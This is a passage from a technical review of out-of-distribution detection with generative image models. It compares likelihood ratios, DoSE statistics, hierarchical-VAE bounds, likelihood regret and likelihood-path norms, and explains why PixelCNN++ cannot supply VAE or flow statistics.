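Ren, Liu and colleagues proposed the other baseline in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). They assume that an input has a background, such as the black area around a digit, and a semantic part that distinguishes the training data. The background can dominate the likelihood. In a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of zero-valued pixels, and images of handwritten digits have many such pixels.

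To cancel the background, their method trains a second model on corrupted copies of the training images, in which a random fraction μ of the pixels have new random values. The corruption destroys the shapes but leaves much of the background, so the second model learns little else. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

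where θ₀ is the background model. An autoregressive model gives each pixel its own log-probability, so a background pixel that both models predict equally well contributes nothing to the difference. A low score means that the full model explains the input hardly better than the background model does, which is suspicious.

With PixelCNN++, the method raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 on FashionMNIST → MNIST and from 0.095 to 0.931 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) reimplemented it on PixelCNN++ and got slightly lower figures, possibly because its network was simpler.

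Morningstar and colleagues applied the same idea to VAEs and Glow, where it failed. On FashionMNIST → MNIST the AUROC was 0.503. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio's AUROC was 0.064 on SVHN, 0.914 on CelebA and 0.520 on CIFAR-100, the same as the likelihood's to three decimal places. Subtracting the background model's likelihood evidently left the ranking almost unchanged. They acknowledge that VAEs and Glow may not separate background from content as an autoregressive model does, and that the ratio might do better on a different model.

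The choice of μ could also have contributed. Morningstar's group fixed it at 0.15, the middle of the range that had worked before. Ren and colleagues had tuned μ and a penalty on the background model's weights using a separate OOD dataset, and usually ended up with μ = 0.3. For the FashionMNIST model this dataset was NotMNIST, on which the AUROC ranged from 0.358 to 0.798 depending on the settings. Fixing μ follows the rule against using OOD examples, but Ren and colleagues had also found a way to tune without them. They used training images with 2% of their pixels altered as substitutes for OOD inputs, and still reached an AUROC of 0.958 on FashionMNIST → MNIST.

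The scores are much closer when each method is judged on the models it was designed for. DoSE-KDE scores 0.998 and 0.973 on the two pairs, and the likelihood ratio scores 0.994 and 0.931. The last figure has a standard error of 0.032 over ten runs, so the difference on CIFAR-10 → SVHN could be due to chance.

### Which statistics did the work?

The paper plots a histogram of every statistic but gives no AUROC for any statistic alone and no results for DoSE with one statistic removed. Readers therefore can't tell how much the KL, the entropy and the reconstruction term each contributed to the rise from 0.931 to 0.998 on FashionMNIST → MNIST. They also can't tell whether Glow's log-determinant would have detected SVHN images without the latent density.

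*WAIC, but Why?* provides a little evidence about the latent density, since it applied the latent-length test to Glow. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, this test had an AUROC of 0.744 on SVHN, 0.229 on CelebA and 0.123 on ImageNet32. As with ResFlow, √d was a poor reference value, because the models placed CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images at average radii between 42 and 54, below the expected 55.4. DoSE uses the training values as its reference, which could explain part of its success on CelebA and ImageNet32, but the log-determinant could also explain it.

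The case for combining the KL, cross-entropy, entropy, reconstruction term and likelihood estimate in a VAE depends mostly on one pair, FashionMNIST → MNIST. With the MNIST model, the likelihood already had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on everything except flipped digits, where DoSE did worse than it. With the FashionMNIST model, the likelihood left little room for improvement on Omniglot (0.995) or noise (0.997 and above). DoSE-KDE matched it on mirror-image clothes at 0.658 and beat it on upside-down clothes, 0.748 to 0.702. The group did not train a VAE on colour images, where the likelihood fails most badly.

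### Useless and misleading statistics

To test whether giving DoSE every available statistic is risky, the group added simulated statistics to the finished DoSE scores for FashionMNIST → MNIST. Some were useless, with the same distribution for clothes and digits, and others were misleading. The misleading ones were random for clothes but always had their most common value for digits, which made every digit look as typical as possible.

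Even 300,000 useless statistics lowered the AUROC by only 0.04. Misleading ones did far more damage, although the paper's figures for them vary. According to a figure caption, roughly 80 misleading statistics lowered the AUROC by 0.01, as much as 10,000 useless ones did. According to the text, it took 100 to noticeably harm DoSE-KDE but only about 20 to noticeably harm DoSE-SVM, and roughly 300 made DoSE perform worse than the other methods.

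Each useless statistic adds noise with a variance of 1 to the gap between the scores of two images, and this noise is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it. But a misleading statistic always favours the digit, by half a nat on average, so 80 of them give every digit an advantage of about 40 nats. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.01, so the clothing image can have been ahead by less than 40 nats in only about one pair in a hundred.

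The authors conclude that there may be no strong need to choose statistics carefully. But they tested this on a pair that DoSE separates by an enormous margin, and on CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 the margin is tiny. Suppose that the gap between the scores of two images from that pair follows a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 3, as three independent Gaussian statistics would give. An AUROC of 0.569 then corresponds to an average gap of only 0.3 nats. With k useless statistics, it becomes

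$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{3+k}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Ten useless statistics would lower it to 0.533, and a hundred to 0.512.

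## Are there more informative statistics inside a VAE?

Morningstar and colleagues computed their five VAE statistics from models with a single layer of two latent variables. Other groups have looked for more informative statistics in deeper VAEs, the encoder's errors, the raw outputs of the encoder and decoder, and priors that more closely fit the latent codes of the training data.

### A separate term for each latent layer

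A hierarchical VAE with three latent layers generates an image from the top down: it draws z₃ from the prior, then z₂ given z₃, then z₁ given z₂, and decodes z₁. In bottom-up inference the encoder works in the opposite direction, from x to z₁, z₂ and finally z₃. The ELBO is then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x|z_1)]+\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(z_1|z_2)}{q(z_1|x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(z_2|z_3)}{q(z_2|z_1)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(z_3)}{q(z_3|z_2)}\right]$$

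The last three terms add up to minus the KL of the whole posterior from the whole prior. Each compares the encoder's values for one layer with the model's prior for that layer. Only the top layer's term is itself minus an average KL. A lower layer's term can have either sign, because the encoder samples z₁ before z₂, while the prior for z₁ depends on z₂.

The lowest layer usually dominates the sum because it has by far the most coordinates. The greyscale image model in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn et al., 2021) has three layers, with 1,568, 16 and 8 coordinates from lowest to highest. If each coordinate's contribution varies independently across familiar images with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, a shift of 5 nats in the top layer is 3.5 standard deviations for that layer but only 0.25 for the total.

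This is a problem because the lowest layer mostly encodes edges and textures that many kinds of image share, so it holds little useful evidence. Havtorn and colleagues trained one model on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST and gave both the same images. The two models' early representations correlated strongly, and the correlation fell in later layers. With a model of celebrity faces, they replaced the encoder's values for the lower layers with the model's predictions from the layers above. As they replaced more layers, a man's sunglasses became ordinary glasses and then disappeared, so the lower layers had stored the unusual detail.

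### Guessing the lower layers

Havtorn and colleagues use this replacement to build a test. They start from a looser bound on the log-likelihood, which the 2019 paper on a deep hierarchical VAE called BIVA had introduced:

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}=\mathbb{E}_{p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k}|x)}\left[\log\frac{p(x|z)\,p(z_{>k})}{q(z_{>k}|x)}\right]$$

The encoder supplies only the layers above k, and the model draws the lowest k layers from its conditional prior. With k = 1 and three layers, the decoder has to reconstruct the image from a z₁ that the model guessed from z₂. With k = 0 the bound is the ordinary ELBO. The test statistic is the log-likelihood ratio

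$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x)=\mathrm{ELBO}(x)-\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x),$$

which measures how much worse the model explains the image when it has to guess the lower layers. A high value is suspicious. Both bounds equal log p(x) minus a divergence from the true posterior, so log p(x) cancels:

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl[p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k}|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\bigr]$$

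The KL on the left is the error of the posterior with guessed lower layers, and the KL on the right is the encoder's usual error. Replacing the ELBO with an importance-weighted estimate shrinks the encoder's error towards zero as the number of samples grows, which isolates the KL on the left. DoSE uses a different KL, which compares the posterior with the prior.

For a model trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, sampling the lowest latent layer from its conditional prior instead of inferring it from the image raised the average code length from 0.420 to 0.476 bits per pixel for clothing and from 0.317 to 0.601 for digits. The log-likelihood ratio is the difference between the two code lengths, so it averages about 44 bits per image for clothing and 223 for digits. Its AUROC was 0.984 with 250 importance samples, compared with 0.268 for the ELBO and 0.593 for the looser bound alone.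 For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.811 with a simple hierarchical VAE and 0.891 with a ten-layer BIVA, compared with 0.083 for the ELBO.

These figures depend on a favourable choice of k. For each OOD dataset, the group reported the result for the k with the highest AUROC, which was 1 for MNIST and 2 for SVHN. With the simple model trained on CIFAR-10, k = 1 gives average ratios of about 14.1 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 7.6 for SVHN, although SVHN, the OOD dataset, should have the higher ratio. With k = 2, the averages are 50.6 and 61.4. Without OOD examples, nobody could tell that k = 2 was the right choice. Havtorn and colleagues suggest computing the ratio for every k and using the ratio that differs most from its usual values, but they did not use that rule to get the reported AUROCs.

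The ratio also loses accuracy where the likelihood already works. On SVHN → CIFAR-10 it scored 0.939, against the ELBO's 0.992. In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a new detector should always at least match the likelihood, and they criticise the ratio for failing to do so. Their formal criterion compares the gaps between average in-distribution and OOD scores, which is questionable because doubling a score doubles its gap without changing how it ranks inputs. Judged by AUROC, DoSE-KDE falls only 0.002 short of matching the likelihood on SVHN → CIFAR-10.

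### Refitting the encoder to one image

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, turn the encoder's unreliability on unfamiliar images into a statistic. They keep the decoder fixed, search for the posterior that gives the test image its highest ELBO, and measure the improvement over the encoder's first attempt:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\max_{\mu,\sigma}\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\mu,\sigma)-\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\mu_{\mathrm{enc}},\sigma_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

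This is the amortisation gap of a single input. To approximate it, their algorithm estimates the log-likelihood with importance sampling, trains the encoder on that one image for a number of gradient steps, and estimates the log-likelihood again. Training the decoder too would defeat the purpose, because a whole network can overfit one image of any kind. With the decoder fixed, only the short latent code can change.

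Likelihood regret raised the AUROC from 0.165 to 0.999 on FashionMNIST → MNIST and from 0.161 to 0.876 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN. It is much less reliable on scenes and faces. When Floto and colleagues tested it with a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.606 on LSUN, a set of scene photographs, compared with 0.833 for the likelihood. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, its AUROC was 0.738, only slightly above the likelihood's 0.676.

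The refitting is also slow. Floto and colleagues measured 2.51 images per second, compared with 32,200 for their own score on the same machine. Part of the difference comes from the 200 importance samples, since their score slowed to 161 images per second when it also used 200 samples. Havtorn and colleagues note that refitting takes even more computation for the large hierarchical VAEs that model complex images.

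Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato look for disagreement between decoders instead. They sample M sets of decoder weights that are all plausible given the training data, rescale the M likelihoods of an image so that they add up to 1, and compute

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_{m}w_m^2},$$

where w_m is the rescaled likelihood under decoder m. The score is M if all the decoders agree and close to 1 if one likelihood dwarfs the rest. A low score is suspicious. With five decoders, an advantage of 5 nats for one of them is enough to lower the score from 5 to 1.05. This statistic leaves the prior and the KL as they are.

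### The likelihood path method

Huang and colleagues keep DoSE's two-stage design but see no criterion behind its choice of statistics. Too few may miss essential information, and too many make the density estimator less accurate.

Their criterion comes from classical statistics. A sufficient statistic keeps all the information in the data about a model's parameters, and a minimal one contains nothing superfluous. By analogy, they keep the means and standard deviations that the encoder outputs for z and the decoder outputs for x, which fully determine both Gaussians. The group calls these numbers the likelihood path because they are intermediate results in computing the likelihood.

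For a colour image the decoder's means alone are 3,072 numbers, so the method reduces everything to three norms:

$$u(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert,\qquad v(x)=\lVert\mu_z(x)\rVert,\qquad w(x)=\lVert\sigma_z(x)\rVert$$

Here x̂ is the reconstruction from the mean code. The decoder's standard deviation is omitted because VAEs usually fix it. COPOD, an outlier detector, then scores each input by how far its three norms lie in the tails of the training values.

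These statistics are closely related to DoSE's. With a standard normal prior, the cross-entropy is a constant plus ½(v² + w²), so the method separates two quantities that DoSE adds together. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed width, u corresponds to the distortion. But the norms are no longer sufficient statistics. Posteriors with standard deviations of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.1) have the same w, but their entropies differ by 1.27 nats, so DoSE's entropy term would distinguish them.

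### What the theorem guarantees

A theorem explains why the encoder and decoder should compensate for each other's failures. It assumes that, after setting aside a fraction ε of the familiar inputs and ε′ of the OOD inputs, every remaining familiar input is at least a distance m from every remaining OOD input. Familiar inputs must have reconstruction errors of at most r, where r < m/2. The encoder must also not compress distances too much, so inputs whose codes are a distance δ apart can be at most Kδ + k apart, where K and k are constants. If the encoder violates this limit, the theorem instead requires that the decoder stretch distances between codes by a factor of at most L, where L ≤ K.

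Write c(x) for the encoder's means and standard deviations taken together. For a familiar input x and an OOD input x′, with probability at least 1 − (ε + ε′), at least one of these inequalities holds:

$$\lVert c(x)-c(x')\rVert\ge\frac{m-k}{K}\qquad\text{or}\qquad d(x',\hat x')\ge\Bigl(1-\frac{L}{2K}\Bigr)m-r+\frac{kL}{2K}$$

The proof considers what happens if the codes are close. The decoder then turns them into similar images, and the familiar input's reconstruction is accurate, so the OOD input's reconstruction also resembles the familiar input. That makes it a bad reconstruction of the OOD input. For example, with m = 10, r = 1, K = 10, L = 5 and k = 0, either the codes are at least 1 apart or the OOD input has a reconstruction error of at least 6.5, while familiar errors never exceed 1. (The paper states the bound on codes for the means and standard deviations separately, but its proof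 covers only the two together.)

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that K, k and L are hard to measure. The distance m also depends on the unknown OOD data, so the theorem cannot be used to certify a particular detector. A more serious problem is that the theorem is about distances between codes, whereas the method measures only their lengths. The group observed that familiar codes lie near a sphere, and wrongly infers that an OOD code far from them must have an unusual length. If the familiar codes occupy one side of the sphere, a code on the opposite side is far from all of them but has the usual length.

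An experiment on the four combinations of latent and pixel overlap gives mixed support to the theory. The group divided inputs according to whether the latent norms and reconstruction errors of familiar and OOD data overlapped, and measured these AUROCs:

| Latent norms | Reconstruction errors | v alone | u alone | ELBO | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Overlap | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
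| Separate | Overlap | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Overlap | Separate | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate | Separate | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The combination is never worse than a single statistic, and in the top two rows the ELBO falls between u and v, as it would if its terms partly cancelled. But the theory implies that v should be the useful statistic when only the latent norms separate the data, and in that case v scored 0.74 while u scored 0.98. The norms complement each other, but apparently not in the way the theory describes.

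### Results against DoSE

Huang and colleagues used a small convolutional VAE that models images less well than Glow. They derived from the theorem that a large latent space helps the encoder keep codes apart, but a small one prevents the decoder from reconstructing unfamiliar images. They therefore also tried a version with two VAEs, taking v and w from one with thousands of latent dimensions and u from one with five or fewer. The table compares AUROCs.

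| Pair | ELBO | DoSE | One VAE | Two VAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 → upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| FashionMNIST → upside-down FashionMNIST | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
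| MNIST → mirrored MNIST | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

A small VAE can evidently match DoSE on Glow, which is useful to know because Morningstar and colleagues did not train a VAE on colour images. But the table does not show that the three norms are better than DoSE's five statistics. The DoSE figures for colour images are the published Glow results, so both the model and the statistics differ. Running DoSE's statistics on the same small VAE would separate the two effects.

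The selection of results also favours the new method. The group tried ten latent sizes from 1 to 10,000, along with different decoders and training objectives, and reported the best test AUROC. Latent size can affect the score greatly. Without COPOD, the AUROC of the latent norm ranged from 0.22 at 100 dimensions to 0.76 at 3,096. The choice of norm, which the sufficiency criterion doesn't determine, matters too. With ordinary Euclidean norms, the combination scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN. It reached 0.99 only after the group replaced each norm with two others, one sensitive to how many entries are large and one to the size of the largest.

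The paper includes the ablation that the DoSE experiments lack. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, COPOD scored 0.96 with u alone, 0.94 with v and 0.93 with w. The best pair, u and w, scored 0.98. On CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, the single statistics scored between 0.56 and 0.59, and all three together scored 0.62. On SVHN, the detector therefore achieves most of its performance with any one of these statistics once it knows that statistic's usual values, and combining them adds a few hundredths.

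### Priors that fit the training codes

The cross-entropy and KL are less informative when the prior fits the training codes badly. A standard normal prior often fits them badly and leaves what *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) describes as holes, regions where the prior density is high but training codes are rare.

Suppose half of the training codes lie near (1, 0) and half near (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, and an OOD input has its code at (0, 1). A standard normal density depends only on distance from the origin, so the OOD code has the same prior density as a code at the centre of either cluster, and even a two-sided test on the cross-entropy would miss it. Under a mixture of two Gaussians fitted to the training codes, however, its log-density is about 99 nats lower than at either cluster's centre.

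Li and colleagues show how a poor fit enters the KL. Averaged over a dataset,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)]=I(x;z)+\mathrm{KL}[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)],$$

where I(x; z) is the mutual information between inputs and codes, and q(z) is the aggregated posterior, the average of the posteriors of all inputs. For familiar data, the last term is simply the prior's misfit. Their correction fits a new distribution to the aggregated posterior after training and uses it in place of the prior when computing the KL. On FashionMNIST → MNIST, the codes of digits were hard to distinguish from samples of the standard normal prior but clearly separate from the codes of clothes. A second correction uses a compressor to adjust for differences in entropy between datasets, and the group reports that the two work better together than separately.

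This correction changes the cross-entropy and the KL but not the posterior entropy or the reconstruction term. It should help DoSE less than it helps a standard VAE, because DoSE's VAEs already learned a prior with 200 Gaussians during training. The time-series paper describes both learning a Gaussian mixture as the prior and fitting a separate density to the aggregated posterior to score inputs.

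*Latent-space metrics for Complex-Valued VAE out-of-distribution detection under radar clutter* (2025) uses a simpler replacement, a single Gaussian fitted to the codes of clutter (unwanted radar echoes). It computes each input's KL from this Gaussian and sets the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate. In the two-cluster example, a single Gaussian would detect the code at (0, 1), because training codes hardly vary in that direction. But its density is highest at the origin, midway between the clusters, where there are no training codes. The radar detector flags only high KLs, so it could miss an input encoded there.

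Other work changes the prior during training. *Density-Informed VAE (DiVAE)* (2025) adds a penalty that aligns the prior's log-density at a code with the density of the data. Its test on real images, MNIST → FashionMNIST, compares average shifts in the ELBO, prior log-density, KL and posterior entropy. This pair is weak evidence about the hard cases because the plain likelihood already separates the two datasets almost perfectly. On synthetic data, one variant separated OOD inputs most strongly but also produced much larger KLs and higher entropies, which the paper describes as over-correction.

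Floto and colleagues tested their tilted prior, which is densest on a sphere, on harder pairs. It raised the AUROC from 0.375 to 0.999 on FashionMNIST → MNIST and from 0.676 to 0.877 on CIFAR-10 → CelebA, although the comparison also changed the reconstruction loss. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN it scored 0.143, below the likelihood's 0.209, and on images of a single uniform colour it scored 0.0. They found that the method fails when OOD images are much simpler than the training images. Its score adds the reconstruction error to the latent penalty, and it flags only high totals, so it treats an image that is unusually easy to reconstruct as in-distribution. A detector that also flags unusually low reconstruction errors, as DoSE does, could catch such images without another change to the prior.

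## Why can PixelCNN++ not use these statistics?

DoSE accepts any number computed from an input, so the procedure itself would run on PixelCNN++ if there were suitable statistics to give it. But Bergamin and colleagues point out that DoSE's original statistics are specific to VAEs and Glow, and that PixelCNN++ cannot provide them. Morningstar and colleagues also acknowledge that other types of model may not provide the same statistics.

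### How PixelCNN++ computes a likelihood

Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*, imagine a continuous colour intensity behind every stored colour value. A network reads the pixels above and to the left, and outputs the weights π, centres μ and widths s of a few logistic distributions, which are bell curves much like Gaussians. The intensity follows the mixture of these curves, and rounding it to a whole number from 0 to 255 gives the stored value x. The probability of x is therefore the mixture's probability for the interval that rounds to x:

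$$P(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{x+0.5-\mu_i}{s_i}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{x-0.5-\mu_i}{s_i}\right)\right],$$

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). At the ends of the scale the interval extends to infinity, so 0 and 255 also get the probability that lies beyond them. This suits CIFAR-10, where 255 is much more common than its neighbours.

With a single curve of width 2 centred on 100, the value 100 has a probability of σ(0.25) − σ(−0.25) ≈ 0.124, or about 3 bits. The value 110 takes about 8.2 bits. The published model averaged 2.92 bits per value on CIFAR-10.

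Each pixel has three colour values. The model predicts red first, then green with centres that shift linearly with the red value, then blue with centres that shift with both the red and green values. The log-likelihood of a 32 by 32 image is the sum of 1,024 log-probabilities, one per pixel. The model never compresses the image into a code or maps it to another space.

### What is missing

| DoSE statistic | What it requires | PixelCNN++ |
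|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and KL | An encoder's posterior and a prior | Has neither |
| Posterior entropy | An encoder's posterior | Has none |
| Reconstruction term | A decoder that reads a latent code | Has none |
| Latent log-density | An invertible map and a base distribution | Has neither |
| Log-determinant | An invertible map between continuous spaces | Has none |
| Log-likelihood | Any tractable model | Computes it exactly |

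PixelCNN++ can use only the log-likelihood. With that single statistic, DoSE is almost the same as the typicality test, because it flags inputs whose log-likelihoods are rare in the training data.

One could try to compute VAE statistics from the two hidden variables PixelCNN++ has for each pixel. The first is the unrounded intensity. Given the stored value x, this intensity must lie in the interval that rounds to x, so its posterior is the predicted distribution truncated to that interval. The KL divergence of this posterior from the predicted distribution is exactly −log P(x), so summing over pixels just gives the negative log-likelihood.

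Salimans and colleagues describe a similar collapse in a variant that adds uniform noise to the pixels and models them as continuous. This variant can be read as a VAE whose latent code is the noisy image. The noise has zero entropy, and the noisy image determines the original perfectly, so the reconstruction term is also zero. The ELBO therefore reduces to the log-likelihood of the noisy image.

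The other hidden variable is the mixture component that produced the pixel. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability r_k of each component k once the pixel's colour is known, and

$$\log P(x)=\sum_k r_k\log P(x|k)-\mathrm{KL}[r\,\|\,\pi].$$

These are real reconstruction and KL terms, but they only describe which of a few mixture components generated one pixel's colour, whereas a VAE's code describes the whole image.

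*PixelVAE++* (2019) describes VAEs that use a PixelCNN as their decoder. Such a model has the parts that PixelCNN++ lacks, so it supplies all five VAE statistics, but it is a different model and its exact likelihood is no longer tractable. Because its decoder can also predict pixels from their neighbours, the latent code may carry little information. If the KL term were near zero for every input, it would be useless for detection.

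### An autoregressive model is also a flow

There is a good objection to all this: an autoregressive model of continuous data is a flow. Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray (2017), in *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation*, start from a model that predicts each value x_i with a Gaussian of mean μ_i and log standard deviation α_i, both computed from the earlier values. Dividing each forecast error by its expected size gives a latent code:

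$$u_i=(x_i-\mu_i)\,e^{-\alpha_i}$$

Each u_i depends only on x_i and earlier values, so the Jacobian is triangular and the log-determinant is −Σα_i. Interpreting the two terms as forecast errors and expected precision is exact here, though it was only approximate for coupling layers.

PixelCNN++ predicts with mixtures, for which subtracting and dividing is not enough. Its continuous variant can use the cumulative distribution function (CDF) instead, which gives the predicted probability of a value no greater than x_i. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) uses this construction to show that flows can represent practically any density. If u_i is the CDF of x_i given the earlier values, the u's of data from the model are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The derivative of a CDF is a density, so the diagonal of the Jacobian contains the conditional densities:

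$$\log\left|\det\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right|=\sum_i\log p(x_i|x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})=\log p(x)$$

The uniform base has a log-density of zero everywhere, so one statistic is constant and the other equals the whole log-likelihood. Splitting the log-likelihood therefore provides no additional information.

With a Gaussian base, the split does vary between inputs. Applying the inverse of the normal CDF, Φ⁻¹, to each u_i gives a Gaussian code for the same model. Other bases are possible. The table shows the two terms, in nats, at pixel values of 0 and 0.2 for a model that predicts one pixel with a Gaussian of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1.

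| Base | Latent log-density at 0 | Log-determinant at 0 | Latent log-density at 0.2 | Log-determinant at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 1.38 | 0 | −0.62 |
| Gaussian | −0.92 | 2.30 | −2.92 | 2.30 |
| Logistic | −1.39 | 2.77 | −3.81 | 3.19 |

In every row the terms add up to 1.38 for the first value and −0.62 for the second. But the log-determinant is higher for the first value with a uniform base, higher for the second with a logistic base, and equal with a Gaussian base. The model's density is the same throughout, so the density alone cannot determine the log-determinant.

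### The same problem in Glow

Glow has this problem as well. Suppose someone adds a last layer that passes every latent coordinate z_j through the standard normal CDF Φ, as *Efficient CDF Approximations for Normalizing Flows* (2022) does to give existing Gaussian-base flows a uniform base. The new layer adds Σ log φ(z_j) to the log-determinant, where φ is the normal density. The latent log-density used to contribute exactly this amount, so every image keeps its likelihood.

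DoSE, however, would have one useful statistic instead of three, because the latent log-density would be zero for every image and the log-determinant would equal the log-likelihood. On CelebA → CIFAR-10, DoSE-KDE's AUROC would presumably fall from 0.861 to about 0.634, the typicality test's AUROC.

The re-encoding that Le Lan and Dinh use to swap the densities of two points also works on a Gaussian in two or more dimensions, so requiring a Gaussian base does not rule it out. It first maps the distribution to a uniform one, then rotates a small region around the midpoint of the two points. The rotation is half a turn at the points' distance from the midpoint and falls to zero at the edge of the region. This rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and undoing the first map restores the original distribution with the two points swapped.

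If a Glow model ended with such a layer, its base distribution would still be Gaussian and its likelihoods would not change. But one chosen face and one chosen CIFAR-10 photograph would swap latent log-densities, and their log-determinants would change to compensate.

### Changing a VAE's latent coordinates

The matching question for a VAE is what happens when an invertible function g replaces the latent variable z with w = g(z), and the decoder undoes g before doing anything else. The model generates the same images as before. The density of w equals the density of z divided by |det ∂g/∂z|, for the posterior and the prior alike. This factor cancels in their ratio, so the KL stays the same. The entropy does not:

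$$H[q(w|x)]=H[q(z|x)]+\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right|\right]$$

The cross-entropy shifts by the same amount. If g is linear, the shift is the same for every input, so it is harmless. For example, doubling each of J coordinates adds J log 2 to both statistics. If g is nonlinear, the shift depends on where the posterior lies.

Making the prior uniform can erase a difference that a detector needs. In the earlier one-coordinate example, two posteriors had the same KL from the standard normal prior, 1.81 nats, but entropies of −0.88 and 0.73. The change of variable w = Φ(z) makes that prior uniform. Both cross-entropies then become zero and both entropies become −1.81, so neither statistic can distinguish the two inputs.

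The KL, the reconstruction term and the likelihood estimate are the same in any latent coordinates, which makes them better founded than the other two. But they still depend on more than p(x), since a VAE with a sufficiently powerful decoder could ignore its latent code and represent the same distribution with a KL of zero for every input.

### Recoding the data

Le Lan and Dinh apply this reasoning to the inputs themselves. They compare detection with classification, where the right label for a photograph does not depend on whether the file is a bitmap, a JPEG or an encrypted copy. By analogy, they propose that a continuous invertible recoding of the inputs should not change which ones a detector flags, given unlimited data and model capacity. Density-based rules violate this principle because a recoding lowers density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it squeezes them together.

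They also show how far this can go. Let s be any continuous positive function of the inputs that stays above some positive number. Replacing only the last coordinate of x with

$$\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

stretches space around x by a factor of p(x)/s(x), so the density after recoding is p(x) divided by this factor, which is s(x). One could thus give the inputs any ranking at all.

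The likelihood threshold and the typicality test can fail on ordinary pixel values without such tampering. In one of their examples, nearly all pixels are shades of black spread over a cube with sides of 10 units. About one in a thousand is white, in a cube with sides of 1 unit, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.) A person would pick out the white pixels as odd, but both tests flag only the dark grey, because the black cube has a thousand times the volume of the white one and so the two densities are equal.

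Zhang and colleagues answer that inputs with zero density still have zero density under any recoding. This gives limited protection because, as Le Lan and Dinh observe, adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere.

The strict form of the argument does not apply to PixelCNN++, because the model assigns probabilities to discrete images, and relabelling discrete images does not change their probabilities. PixelCNN++ still gives images of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs, so a score can be unaffected by relabelling and still be a poor detector.

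For continuous data, Le Lan and Dinh suggest scoring inputs by the ratio of two densities, because the stretching factor cancels. This requires explicitly choosing a background distribution. A VAE's KL is an average log-ratio of posterior to prior, so changing the latent coordinates leaves it unchanged for the same reason.

### Can a trained network's coordinates still be informative?

These constructions show that the density does not determine the split, but the split in a particular trained network may still be useful. Nobody adds a layer of normal CDFs to Glow before running DoSE, and Le Lan and Dinh say that, to their knowledge, people rarely tamper with input features to mislead density-based methods.

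A trained Glow's coordinates are also far from arbitrary. Coupling layers restrict the maps that the network can represent, and Morningstar and colleagues initialized their networks to the identity, apart from some rearranging of pixels. On CelebA → CIFAR-10, DoSE far outperformed the typicality test using the same trained models, which is direct evidence that the coordinates were informative. Huang and colleagues also argue for model-specific statistics more generally, because a test designed to work against every alternative may have little power against the ones that matter.

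The reply is convincing within its scope, but it means that each statistic has to be tested separately on each architecture. The high likelihoods of SVHN came from the log-determinant in an ordinary Glow and from the latent density in the constant-volume version. A statistic's success with one flow is therefore weak evidence that it will work with another, even if the two flows' likelihoods are equally good.

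The performance of some statistics can change considerably within one training run. Bergamin and colleagues compared two checkpoints of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, both at 3.62 bits per dimension. On SVHN, a test based on the gradient of the log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.794 at one checkpoint and 0.689 at the other, while the typicality test's AUROC barely changed (0.865 and 0.853).

### Tests designed for autoregressive models

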